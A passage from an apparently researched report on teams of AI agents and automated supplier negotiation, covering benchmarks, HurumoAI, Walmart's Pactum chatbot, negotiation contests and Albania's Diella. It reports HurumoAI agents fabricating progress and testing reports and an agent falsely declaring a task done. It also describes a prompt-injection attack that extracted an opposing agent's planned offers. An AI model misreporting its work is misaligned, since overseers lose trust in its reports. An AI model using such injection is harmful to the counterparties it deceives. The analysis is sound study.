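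A team of agents loses information even when every agent is right, because the agents have to compress their findings into messages, whereas a single agent keeps everything it has read in one history. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) call this loss a "coordination tax" in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. The number of links between agents also matters. A lead with n workers needs n links, but a debate among n agents needs n(n − 1)/2, or three links for three agents and 28 for eight. Xian and colleagues note that human firms also slow down as the paths between their staff multiply.

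*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured this in teams of agents that build web applications. Each agent processed the least text in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams. This doesn't show that eight is the best team size, because the total cost kept rising as teams grew and the amount of text doesn't measure the quality of the application.

### TheAgentCompany

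Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), a group based mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, ran an early test of agents in an office setting. *TheAgentCompany* simulates a small software firm with internal websites for code, documents, project plans and chat. The agent gets a work computer and can message simulated colleagues, each with a name, a job and a list of responsibilities. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes the colleagues' replies. The 175 tasks cover programming, project management, human resources, administration and finance, and took about 3,000 hours to prepare.

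Each task has checkpoints, such as finding the right file or asking the right finance director about an ambiguous form, and each checkpoint is worth points. Simple programs do most of the checks, though a language model grades some of the less structured work. An agent that passes every checkpoint scores 100%. Otherwise, its score is half the share of points it earned, so three points out of four gives 37.5%. The rule suits office work, where one wrong figure makes a whole expense claim wrong.

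The best of the first models tested on *TheAgentCompany* completed 24.0% of the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, added in 2025, completed 30.3% and scored 39.3% with partial credit, at about $4 per task. These two figures imply that it earned only about a quarter of the available points on the tasks it failed, so most of its failures weren't near misses. The scores are now mainly of historical interest because the newest models tested date from 2025. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) builds on the same simulated firm to test agents with a much larger set of tools.

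Agents did worse on administrative and financial tasks than on programming, although most people would find the programming harder. Xu and colleagues suspect this is because developers concentrate on coding and companies' private paperwork is rarely available for training. In one task, an agent asked a colleague whom it should introduce itself to next. The colleague named Chen Xinyi, but the agent declared the task finished without contacting her.

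They also compared a single agent with a team, both running on GPT-4o. The single agent completed 15 tasks (8.6%), and the team, called OWL RolePlay, completed seven (4.0%). The team's main agent delegated web browsing to a specialist agent, which often ran out of steps. The main agent then revised its plan and delegated the browsing again, but the specialist often failed to resume where it had stopped. Dividing the work seems to have hurt the team's performance, but the two systems also read web pages differently, one as text and the other as images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having a team.

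### HurumoAI

The tasks in TheAgentCompany had clear goals. In the summer of 2025, the journalist Evan Ratliff gave a team of agents the much vaguer goal of starting and running a technology company. He described the results in his podcast *Shell Game* and in the Scientific American interview *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*. The company, HurumoAI, had two agents as co-founders and three as employees. Kyle was chief executive, Ash Roy was chief technology officer and Megan ran marketing. Newser's *Startup founder goes all in on AI workers chaos ensues* reports that Ratliff built them on Lindy.AI, a commercial agent platform, and that they had memories and could use email, Slack, text messages and the phone.

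They did produce a website for procrastinators, called Sloth Surf. A user who is about to watch videos describes them instead, and an agent watches them and emails a summary. Ratliff said in 2026 that it had a decent number of users, but the company had made no money and Kyle's pitches to investors had failed.

The agents' reports were much less dependable than the product. According to R&D World, Ash once gave a detailed account of a 40% improvement in performance on mobile phones when nobody had done any development work. Dataconomy, relaying Ratliff's article in *Wired*, reports that the agents also invented much of the user testing and marketing activity. Ratliff got used to the fabrications, and estimated that about 10% of what the agents told him was false.

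If a decision relies on five reports, each with a 10% chance of being false, and the errors are independent, all five are true only 59% of the time. Ratliff couldn't tell in advance which reports were false, so he had to check them all, which removed much of the benefit of delegating. Ordinary software could do some of this checking. A code repository records every change to a program, so a rule could reject any progress report that doesn't point to a recorded change. Passing this check wouldn't prove that the app had become faster, but the rule would have exposed a week in which nobody had changed the code.

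The agents also had trouble stopping. Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* describes how, after Ratliff asked about their weekend, they invented hiking trips, then kept planning a company outing without him until they had used up $30 of prepaid credit. He then limited each agent's turns in meetings, and they often spent them complimenting each other.

HurumoAI is weak evidence against putting an agent in charge of others, because Kyle was in charge only according to his instructions. Science News reports that the software gave him no control over the other agents, and nobody had set them up to follow him. Seymour Cash, the manager agent in Anthropic's office shop, could at least refuse a discount.

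This confused the only human employee, an intern called Julia, who knew when she applied that her managers would be agents. They forgot tasks they had given her, and one sent her 11 Slack messages in a minute. Megan dismissed her by voicemail and later contacted her on Slack as though she still worked there. The agents needed a shared staff record that only an authorised person could change and that every agent had to read before writing to her. Without one, it isn't clear that the company had made any decision about her job.

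### Where teams help and where they hurt

Kim and colleagues, at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran a more controlled comparison. They gave single agents and teams the same instructions, tools and total number of reasoning rounds, so a team couldn't win just by having more attempts. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Besides the three arrangements above, they tried a hybrid, in which a lead agent directs worker agents that can also message each other.

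The table gives the single agents' average success rate and each type of team's relative difference from it.

| Task | Single agent | Independent | Lead agent | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Common office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −15% | −3% | −5% |
| Planning in a crafting game | 56.8% | −70% | −50% | −42% |

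Teams gain a lot in financial analysis, where those with a lead agent solved 63.1% of the tasks. One worker could study regulatory news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, without waiting for each other. The crafting game is the reverse, because each move depends on the last. To make a wall out of a stone called diorite, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stones and crafted the wall in three turns. A team had one agent look up the recipe and another check an inventory that every agent could already see, and the agents then had to exchange messages about it.

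A firm should therefore look at how well a decision can be split into separate tasks before it builds a team of agents. Collecting facts about 20 possible suppliers is easy to split, but running a company like NovaMind through a price rise probably isn't, because each week's choice depends on how customers responded to the previous one. Teams made little difference in either direction on the office tasks, which are the closest to everyday administration.

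Independent agents improved financial analysis by 57%, even though the software only joined their answers together without comparing them. Agents with a lead improved it by 81%, so most of that gain seems to have come from working in parallel, and at most about a third from anything the lead did. The 81% gain is therefore weaker evidence for supervision than it first appears.

Teams also used more text than a single agent with the same performance. Independent agents used about 1.6 times as much, teams with a lead 3.9 times, and hybrids 6.2 times. Averaged over all tasks and arrangements, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents.

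Kim and colleagues report that errors grow 17.2-fold among independent agents but only 4.4-fold among agents working under a lead. These figures are estimates, based on the text the agents produced, of the extra work that coordination failures cause, not of how often teams fail. Independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks on average, about 1.2 times the 53.4% rate for single agents. Error growth did not significantly predict performance once the researchers had accounted for other features of the teams.

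They also propose a rule of thumb that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, but their averages include exceptions. Debate helped with office tasks, where single agents succeeded 62.9% of the time, and a lead agent reduced performance by 19% on a set of command-line tasks where single agents succeeded 34.4% of the time. If the rule holds even roughly, teams will become less useful as models improve, because single agents will pass 45% on more tasks. The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025.

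Their full statistical model picked the best arrangement for 87% of held-back cases, against 20% for guessing. It was much worse at predicting how well a team would do, explaining 37.3% of the variation in success rates. A simple version that used only the AI model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0%, so the detailed measures of teamwork added almost nothing to that prediction. Some of the smaller differences between arrangements may be noise. For software repair, each combination of AI model and arrangement attempted just 20 tasks, so the 3% loss with a lead agent amounts to about three tasks out of 160.

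### How teams fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) identified 14 types of failure by closely reading 150 logs from teams of agents. They then used a language model to label 1,642 logs from seven agent frameworks. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports shares for most of these types. It presents them as results from its own agents, but its total for misalignment matches Cemri and colleagues' to the decimal, so the shares probably come from the earlier paper.

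| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the system | 44.2% | Repeating finished steps (15.7%); disobeying the task's instructions (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Drifting off the task (7.4%); failing to ask about something unclear (6.8%) |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | Approving a wrong result (9.1%); stopping too early (6.2%) |

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) cites an older breakdown of about 42% for design and 37% for misalignment, which leaves about 21% for checking. The exact shares depend on which logs the researchers include, but the order of the categories stays the same.

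Many of these failures, such as repeating a step, drifting off task or stopping too soon, can also happen to an agent working alone. Two types that require a second agent, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, account for just 0.8% and 1.9%. These figures may be low partly because withheld information is hard to see in a log, since whoever labels it has to notice that an agent knew something and didn't mention it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found more failures of this kind. In 300 of its 1,430 logs where agents had mishandled evidence, an agent had ignored a relevant result or failed to share it with agents that needed it.

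*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) matches the three categories to three places where a firm can put a check: the instructions each agent receives, the handover from one agent to the next, and the test that decides when the work is finished. In the packaging example, a check at the handover would require agent B to attach the page where it found the delivery time. Without that check, the next agent would see only "ten days", stated as fact.

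*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case of this kind. Agents estimating the probability of an outcome worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another case, the agents criticised each other's answers, and an agent that had been right gave way to the majority. The first team needed a check on the evidence, and the second needed some way to keep the minority answer on record. More discussion would not necessarily have helped either team.

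Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models won't be enough. In a passage quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent*, they compare teams of agents to organisations that have capable people but fail because their structure is flawed. They are probably right about some failures. Kyle would still have had no control over his colleagues if he had run on a better model. But the most common failure in the table is repeating finished steps, which a better model seems likely to do less often. Kim and colleagues found that stronger models did better in every arrangement.

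Teams whose agents work for different organisations can fail in further ways. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents with separate owners and private information. Such a team may never discover that a member has the ability it needs, because no agent can see what the others can do.

### A simulated year

The tasks in these comparisons are short, but a company has to keep track of its plans for months. In *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?*, Zhu, Yue and colleagues (2026) simulated a year at a software firm with 15 agents acting as a boss, managers and workers in technology, marketing and strategy. Their system, TaskWeave, breaks the yearly plan into quarters, months and weeks. At each level it forms a plan, divides it into tasks, summarises the results of the workers' tasks, and revises the plan accordingly. Agents can delegate only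 along set paths, so the managers' roles are built into the software, unlike Kyle's at HurumoAI.

Using Gemini 2.0 Flash, the agents completed 87% of their weekly plan items on time and 99% eventually. The figures for monthly plans were lower, at 82% and 93%, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the longer chains of commitments the agents had to track. Weaker models did worse, and one never produced plans structured enough to score.

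These rates are far better than anything in TheAgentCompany, but they measure something much easier. A Gemini model wrote the checklist for each plan, which may have suited the Gemini agents. The researchers then estimated completion from summaries of the agents' work, so an agent like Ash, who claimed a 40% improvement in mobile performance, might have done quite well. The simulated firm also could not run out of money. The simulation does support the narrower claim that agents can keep a year's plans consistent with each other.

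TaskWeave's record-keeping could be useful in a real firm. It saves every result in a common store, along with the agent that produced it, the earlier results that agent relied on and the tools it used. If B's wrong delivery time had been saved this way, a person could have found every later decision that depended on it. Such records would help people correct a team's decisions, even if they didn't help the team make better ones initially.

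### Agents that play patients, doctors and managers

Some decisions have no correct answer because the people affected want different things. A clinic can shorten its patients' waits by letting doctors sit idle between appointments or by paying for overtime. An optimisation program can find the best schedule, but someone has to set the weights it gives to waiting, idle time and overtime. In *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could supply those weights.

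In the clinic study, agents representing patient intake, the medical provider and the scheduler rated waiting, idle time and overtime from 1 to 9. In two versions, they revised their ratings over three rounds, exchanging only numbers in one and also arguments in the other. A third version averaged the first ratings without discussion. The initial ratings differed between roles and responded sensibly to conditions at the clinic. Discussion could weaken that response and erase or even reverse the differences between roles, which averaging preserved.

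The loss is easy to miss. Suppose the agents first rate waiting time at 9, 5 and 4, an average of 6, and after discussion all give it a 7. A hospital manager who sees only the final ratings can't tell that the agents disagreed, and might reasonably take the 7 as a compromise between patients, doctors and schedulers. James Zou, a Stanford computer scientist, has observed something similar in teams with an expert member. He told Science News that agents told which of them is the expert still look for a compromise instead of deferring.

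In a study of emergency departments by Boresta and colleagues, agents in the roles of patient, physician and operations manager chose between pairs of options. Each option combined an average waiting time with weekly opening hours for a unit that treats minor injuries. The choices depended largely on which option came first. After accounting for order, the waiting times and opening hours helped to predict the choice in only two of the six combinations of model and role tested.

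An agent that picks whichever option comes first isn't representing patients, even if it has been told to. A hospital could easily detect this by asking every question twice, with the order of the options reversed, and discarding the answers that changed. The experiments ran Qwen3.5 models on the researchers' own computers, so larger models may do better. The researchers also had no ratings from real patients or doctors to compare against, so even consistent agents might have had the wrong priorities.

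### Borrowing from human organisations

Xian and colleagues propose that developers use what researchers know about human organisations, adapted to the ways agents differ from people. Their criterion is simple. An organising principle H is worth having if the system S performs better with it, on average over a set of tasks, than with a baseline principle H₀:

E[R(S; H)] > E[R(S; H₀)]

Here R is the measure of performance. The inequality is almost trivial, but checking it requires a comparison that many agent companies lack. For example, nobody ran HurumoAI with one agent and no job titles to see whether Sloth Surf would have appeared sooner.

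They discuss how to divide the work among agents. A medical system can have a cardiologist agent and a radiologist agent, as a hospital has departments, or it can give each agent one stage of a fixed procedure. Specialists let the system consult whichever expertise a case needs. Fixed stages make it easier to enforce rules and to find the step where something went wrong. Fixed stages seem better for purchasing, because auditors have to reconstruct decisions.

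Another design choice is what to buy from outside. A firm's own agent could learn to operate every program the firm uses, which would require a very capable model. Or it could pass requests to agents run by the software's suppliers, in which case a simpler model would be enough, but the firm would see less of how the work gets done. Xian and colleagues point out that such design choices also affect who is legally liable when the system fails.

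The comparison with human firms is weakest when agents check each other's work. Companies have a second person approve a payment partly because that person has different knowledge, reports to someone else and could lose their job for approving a fraud. Two agents running on the same model have the same training, and neither has a job to lose. A job title changes an agent's instructions, but Xian and colleagues concede that agents don't keep to their roles consistently over long exchanges, and the emergency-department agents barely kept to theirs for a single choice.

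Voting among agents prevents fewer errors when the agents tend to make the same mistakes. *The Six Sigma Agent* proposes having several agents do the same step and accepting the answer they agree on. If five agents are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority is wrong only about 0.9% of the time. If half of each agent's errors instead come from something that misleads all of them, such as an ambiguous contract, the majority is wrong about 5.1% of the time, and adding agents cannot bring this below 5%. These rates are invented, but shared errors are plausible given that Anthropic's identical agents made matching choices.

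The objection applies when agents check work, but not when they divide it. The financial-analysis teams did well even though every agent in a team ran on the same model, because each agent read different documents. Zou's team at Stanford built a similar system, a simulated drug company called the Virtual Biotech. A lead agent directs ten types of scientist agent and a critic looks for mistakes. Together they organised data from 55,984 clinical trials, each of which is largely a separate job.

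Giving a reviewer different information can also make its check more independent, even when the model stays the same. A reviewer that reads only B's summary of the packaging supplier will probably accept the summary's figure of ten days, and so will four more reviewers with the same summary. If a reviewer has to copy the delivery clause from the contract, it has a decent chance of finding the ten weeks, and a program can then compare the two numbers.

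## Automated negotiation with suppliers

Software has negotiated with real suppliers since at least January 2021, when Walmart began a trial in Canada. Such software usually negotiates a few terms of one contract with a supplier that a person has already picked. This is a much narrower job than those of the agents that ran shops and simulated companies.

### The negotiation mandate

Before the software contacts anyone, people at the buying firm choose the suppliers and decide which terms are negotiable. They also set a target and a walk-away point, the worst deal the firm would accept. These choices make up the mandate, a form of delegated authority. The software then exchanges offers with each supplier in a chat window.

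To compare offers, the software needs a figure for how much the firm would pay to improve each term. Chain Store Age reports that analysts at Pactum, whose software Walmart uses, begin each project by mapping what they call the buyer's "value function".

Suppose a firm spends €100,000 a year on cardboard boxes and pays the supplier after 30 days. It borrows money at 7.3% a year, or 0.02% a day, so each extra day before payment is worth €20 a year. If P is the new annual price and D the number of days until payment, the firm's yearly gain is

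V = (100,000 − P) + 20 × (D − 30)

The mandate sets a target of €1,000 and a walk-away point of €300. It lets the software agree to payment terms of 10 to 60 days and allows each side two offers. The supplier is short of cash and wants to be paid sooner.

| Offer | Annual price | Payment | Gain to the firm | What the software does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | €98,000 | 30 days | €2,000 | Waits for a reply |
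| Supplier | €100,000 | 10 days | −€400 | Makes another offer |
| Software | €98,600 | 10 days | €1,000 | Waits for a reply |
| Supplier | €99,100 | 10 days | €500 | Accepts |

The software accepts €500 because no rounds remain and the offer is above the walk-away point. The new terms then enter the firm's contract and payment systems. At Walmart this happens automatically, according to Chain Store Age.

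Suppose the supplier's last offer had been €98,500 with payment after 10 days, in return for three years of guaranteed orders. The formula gives a gain of €1,100, which exceeds the target, but the system must refer the offer to a person. Nobody authorised it to commit the firm for three years, and the formula has no term for the risk that the firm will need fewer boxes. A last offer with a gain below €300 would also go to a person, or the negotiation would end.

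A language model can write the messages and work out what the supplier is asking for, but ordinary software should compare the offer with the mandate, because that comparison is arithmetic.

### Walmart's small suppliers

The fullest account of such a system in use is Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (2022), co-written by Michael DeWitt, the Walmart manager who revived the project after the pandemic delayed it. Walmart had more than 100,000 suppliers. About 20% of them had standard terms that Walmart often hadn't negotiated, because hiring enough buyers to do so would have cost more than it gained.

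Walmart Canada invited around 100 small suppliers to negotiate with Pactum's chatbot, and 89 took part. They supplied things Walmart uses but doesn't sell, such as shopping carts and fleet services. Over three months, the chatbot asked them for discounts or more time to pay. In return, it could offer 30, 60 or 90 days' notice before Walmart ended a contract, which Walmart could otherwise end immediately. It could also offer some suppliers the chance to sell more to Walmart.

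The chatbot reached a deal with 64% of the 89 suppliers, in an average of 11 days. Walmart saved an average of 1.5% on the spending it negotiated and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days. Walmart had estimated that deals with 20% of the suppliers would make the system pay for itself.

By November 2022 Walmart was also using the software in the United States, Chile and South Africa, and for some transport contracts and goods for resale. The chatbot had closed deals with 68% of the suppliers it approached, with average savings of 3%, and could run 2,000 negotiations at once. The pilot had reached deals with 64% of the suppliers that took part, but only about 57% of those invited, so the success rate may have risen by more than four percentage points. But the countries and types of goods had changed too, so better software may not be the reason.

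The 2021 chatbot led suppliers through structured scripts, built from scenarios that Walmart's buyers had created. Some suppliers complained that they couldn't return to an earlier step. The chatbot was therefore more like an interactive form than an agent like Claudius, which ran Anthropic's office shop. So although it is the best-documented success in automated buying, it is weak evidence about what a language model would do with more freedom.

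Later claims about scale are less well supported. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants’ jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) repeats a claim from Pactum's own website that Walmart has used Pactum's bots to extend payment terms with thousands of suppliers. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone as all running AI negotiators that agree binding terms. In *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, however, Revilla and Saenz (2025) report that Walmart's software agrees restocking terms for some cheap, frequently bought goods without human approval, but that an expert at Maersk approves the final agreement. They class Vodafone's system as only semi-autonomous.

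### The missing comparison group

Walmart's figures don't show how much of the saving came from the chatbot, because there was no comparison group. Walmart's buyers nominated suppliers they thought would welcome a negotiation, and the company concentrated on cases where it saw a clear opportunity for better terms. Many of those suppliers might have given a discount to anyone who asked. A standard email offering 60 days' notice in return for 1.5% off might have done nearly as well.

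Walmart could have tested this by randomly dividing 300 suitable suppliers into three groups: one to negotiate with the chatbot, one to get the standard email and one to hear nothing. If prices a year later were 1.5% lower in the chatbot group and 1% lower in the email group than in the third, the bargaining itself would account for only half a percentage point. Waiting a year matters because a supplier can grant a discount now and recover it at the next renewal. A fourth group that dealt with human buyers would show whether the software bargains well or is useful only because it is cheap enough to use with every supplier.

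The payment terms are also hard to value, because the account doesn't give the starting average. At the borrowing cost in the cardboard example, moving from 30 days to 35 is worth 0.1% of spending, while moving from 10 days to 35 is worth 0.5%.

Walmart's evidence that suppliers liked the system is also incomplete, because the interviewers spoke only to suppliers that had reached a deal. Of those interviewed, 83% described the system as easy to use.

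### A competition between negotiating agents

Researchers can control negotiations between agents much more tightly. In February 2025 a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) invited people to write instructions for a negotiating agent, then had the agents bargain with each other. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) first reported on 253 participants and about 120,000 negotiations. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) puts the published paper's total at more than 180,000. According to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, the agents haggled over a chair, a rental contract and the terms of a job.

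Agents instructed to be friendly and empathetic reached deals more often. Those instructed to be domineering got better terms when they reached a deal, but other agents often walked away from the most ruthless. The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared for each negotiation by writing out its goals, possible concessions and walk-away point, and took precautions to keep these notes from the other side. It reached a deal 81% of the time and claimed more value than 93% of the other agents, and its counterparts were unusually satisfied.

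Every agent ran on the same model with the same settings, so the competition compares instructions and can't show whether a stronger model would have won better terms.

Inject+Voss, built by a Pactum employee, claimed the most value of any agent by using prompt injection, which is text that gets an agent to follow orders from somebody with no right to give them. It sent the other agent a message disguised as a system instruction, asking for its planned offers from the opening one to the last. Its counterparts were less satisfied than those of almost any other agent, so it did not win the overall prize. Pungas warns in *How I Negotiated My Way To Being 'Most Valuable'* that simpler methods also worked on unprotected agents, such as asking them to repeat their offers or slowly proposing worse terms.

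A firm can protect its walk-away point by keeping it out of the model's input. If only the fixed rule contains the €300 figure, no message can extract it from the model. The supplier might still find it by starting with a high price and lowering it by €10 at a time until the software accepts, which would leave the firm with barely more than its minimum. This is a good reason to limit the number of rounds.

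### Anthropic's market for used belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether a stronger model gets better terms. In December 2025 Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each person got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents traded on Slack without consulting the employees, and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees exchanged the actual goods, including a snowboard identical to the one its buyer already owned.

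Anthropic ran this market in four parallel versions, and people exchanged goods based on only one of them. In two versions, all agents used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less; the average price in the market was $20.05. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and for $38 when Haiku did.

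The people with the weaker model don't seem to have noticed. On a scale where 4 meant that a deal was fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals at 4.06 and Opus's at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed version and Opus in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. This comparison is too small to rule out that people noticed a difference, since 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant. The fairness ratings are better evidence, though it's hard to judge a fair price for something like a broken bike.

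Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices once Anthropic had adjusted for aggressive sellers' higher initial asking prices. Instructions did separate the winners from the losers in the MIT-led competition, perhaps because competitors had time to test and refine whole strategies, whereas most of Anthropic's employees just named a style they liked in a short interview.

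A price difference of 12 or 13% is large compared with the 3% Walmart saved. The difference would probably be much smaller for cardboard boxes than for a used bike, because the supplier's costs and its rivals' prices leave less room for bargaining. A small supplier with a weak agent could still lose a percentage point or two on every contract without realising it.

### Taking the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built largely by researchers at Microsoft, in which customers' agents compare offers from several businesses. The agents search for a restaurant or a contractor, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, and pay for one of the offers they receive. When three identical businesses appeared in the search results, the leading models chose each about equally often, regardless of its place in the list.

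The order in which offers arrived mattered far more. Depending on the model and the market, agents accepted the first offer 60 to 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Even GPT-4.1, in the test where it was least biased, took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

These rates alone don't show that the customers lost out, because the other offers may have been no better than the first. Another experiment suggests that agents choose badly when they have many options. With 100 search results instead of three, the benefit to customers fell by 4.3% when GPT-4o was choosing and by 65.4% when Claude Sonnet 4 was. The researchers suspect that accepting early offers and having more text to read both contributed to the fall.

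These were consumer purchases by models from 2025, and newer models may wait longer before choosing, but a firm doesn't have to rely on that. Its buying system can hold all quotes until a deadline and then show them to the agent together, so a supplier whose owner answers emails in the evening isn't at a disadvantage. If the goods are identical, the system can sort the quotes by price, and the agent doesn't need to choose.

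### Why this is easier than running a shop

Walmart's chatbot had a narrower task than Claudius. It discussed a short list of terms with a supplier that already had a contract, while Claudius had to decide what to sell, what to charge and whom to believe, and any customer could propose something new, such as a contract for onions. Walmart also started with suppliers it had approved in advance, which makes invented credentials much less useful. In Magentic Marketplace, several weaker models paid more to businesses that claimed fake awards. A private firm can choose whom to invite, unlike a government that has to open a tender to every qualified bidder.

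A failed negotiation also does little harm, because the old terms stay in force and deliveries continue. An agent that runs a shop can't fall back on a previous arrangement when it can't determine what to order.

Errors don't build up, because a bad deal with one supplier doesn't affect the next negotiation. If each of 2,000 negotiations has a 1% chance of going wrong, the firm can expect about 20 bad contracts, most of them small. At the same error rate, a single process of 2,000 steps that all had to succeed would almost certainly fail.

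The exception is a mistake in the mandate, which affects every contract. Suppose somebody enters the firm's borrowing cost as 73% instead of 7.3%. The formula then values each extra day at €200, so the software accepts a 5.7% price increase in return for payment after 60 days and records a gain of €300. The firm actually loses €5,100 a year on the boxes, and by the end of the week it may have made the same mistake with a thousand other suppliers. Checking every proposed deal against a separate ceiling on price increases would catch this.

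The narrow mandate works partly because people at the firm still make the harder decisions: whether it needs the boxes, which suppliers are dependable and how much a day's delay is worth. The software's good record covers only the purchasing work that remains after those decisions.

### What the supplier can lose

The formula in the cardboard example measures only the buyer's gain. Suppose the supplier borrows at 18.25% a year, so each day of waiting costs it €50. The deal in the table, €900 off with payment 20 days sooner, leaves the supplier €100 better off and the buyer €500 better off. If the buyer instead insists on paying after 60 days at the old price, it gains €600 and the supplier loses €1,500. Software that follows the formula will choose the second deal, even though it leaves the two firms together €900 worse off than before.

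Suppliers can refuse an offer, but a small one that depends on Walmart may feel unable to. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers behind the MIT-led competition, told Walsh that a side with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even when the other side treats it coldly. The share of suppliers that accept is therefore an ambiguous measure of success, because it can reflect how good the offers were or how much the suppliers needed the customer.

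Suppliers that decline to negotiate may be asked again. Pactum's product page *Capture savings* advertises a feature for relaunching negotiations with them in one click. This takes the buyer almost no effort, but a shop fitter with four employees has to find the time to answer again.

Suppliers also want to compete on more than price, and a script may leave little room for that. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* adds that suppliers without a current contract often suspect that buyers run automated negotiations only to push down the current supplier's price. But automated negotiation isn't always worse for suppliers than dealing with a person. The president of a bakery-equipment maker in Walmart's pilot told Harvard Business Review that in face-to-face negotiations he often has to answer questions he hasn't seen in advance. Several other suppliers in the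 pilot would still have preferred to meet a buyer.

### What buying products decided in 2026

By 2026 vendors were selling software for nearly every step between an employee's request and the supplier's invoice. In March Pactum (2026) announced an agent that works inside the widely used purchasing systems SAP and Coupa. It checks purchase requests against contracts and approved price lists, then starts other agents that negotiate. In October Pactum (2026) added an agent that handles the requests, and claimed that it cuts the time requests take by 90%. This is the company's own figure, and it doesn't measure whether the purchases are better.

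| Software | What it can decide without approval | What goes to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Pactum's negotiating agents | Whether to accept a deal within the buyer's limits | Anything outside those limits |
| Pactum's request checker | Corrections to a request; whether a negotiation is worthwhile | Discrepancies that it flags |
| Duvo.ai's supplier software | Whether to accept a supplier's price for each product | Suppliers who are angry or reject too many offers |

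The table follows the vendors' descriptions, and each customer can set tighter limits. Pactum (2026) said in May that more than 50 of the world's largest enterprises rely on its agents, but did not say how many let the agents close deals unsupervised. Other products decide less. PYMNTS's *Procurify Deploys Fully Agentic Procurement Platform to Eliminate Manual Buying Processes* (2026) describes agents that guide employees through a request, assign accounting codes to orders and match invoices to purchases. This work is mostly clerical, although a wrong match could lead the firm to pay money it doesn't owe.

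Firms have an incentive to drop human approval as they grow. If a buyer spends three minutes checking each deal, 2,000 deals take 100 hours, and a buyer checking that quickly may approve nearly everything anyway. The co-founder of Gain, which sells a negotiating agent called Natalie, told Modern Retail that a person should always stay involved, but that once a firm trusts the software it can choose how often to check in. A monthly check-in can catch a bad contract only after it has been agreed. Revilla and Saenz point out that the company remains responsible for the software's mistakes, however closely it supervises the software.

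Duvo.ai's software appears to have more discretion than Pactum's. Pactum's customers set the limits before negotiations start, whereas Duvo.ai's system estimates an acceptable price range itself, based on the costs of materials, labour and transport and a reasonable margin for the supplier. It then replies to the supplier on the retailer's behalf. If its estimate of labour costs is too low, it will reject fair prices, and its figures will make those rejections look justified.

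The company's chief executive, Tomas Cupr, says that nobody should expect the system to be fully autonomous, and a person takes over when a supplier gets angry or turns down too many offers. That rule does not depend on how much money is at stake. A supplier that politely accepted a price below its costs would not trigger it, and the retailer might not learn of the problem until deliveries stopped.

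## Albania's AI minister for public procurement

Walmart's chatbot negotiated with suppliers that its buyers had already picked, but a government generally has to let any qualified firm bid for a large contract and explain afterwards why the winner won. These rules exist partly to stop officials from steering public money to their friends. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that Diella, a chat assistant on the government's website, would become a minister and take charge of public tenders, with the aim of ending such corruption. As of November 2026 there is no public evidence that Diella has awarded a tender.

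### From chat assistant to "minister"

Diella, whose name comes from the Albanian word for "sun", started on 19 January 2025 as the virtual assistant of e-Albania, the portal where Albanians apply for certificates and other public services. According to the government's own profile of Diella, which appears in JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*, the assistant had 972,000 interactions by September 2025, and 36,000 documents from the portal carried its digital stamp.

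The National Agency for Information Society, known as AKSHI, developed Diella with Microsoft, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* (2025). Diella reportedly runs on OpenAI's language models, which Microsoft supplies through its Azure cloud service, and AKSHI wrote the scripts that guide its answers. Diella therefore combines ordinary parts, namely a bought-in model, some scripts and an existing portal. It isn't clear that this combination is an agent. An IT specialist interviewed in DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) called it "just a chatbot", and DW noted that the government had given no details of Diella's training data, code or human supervision.

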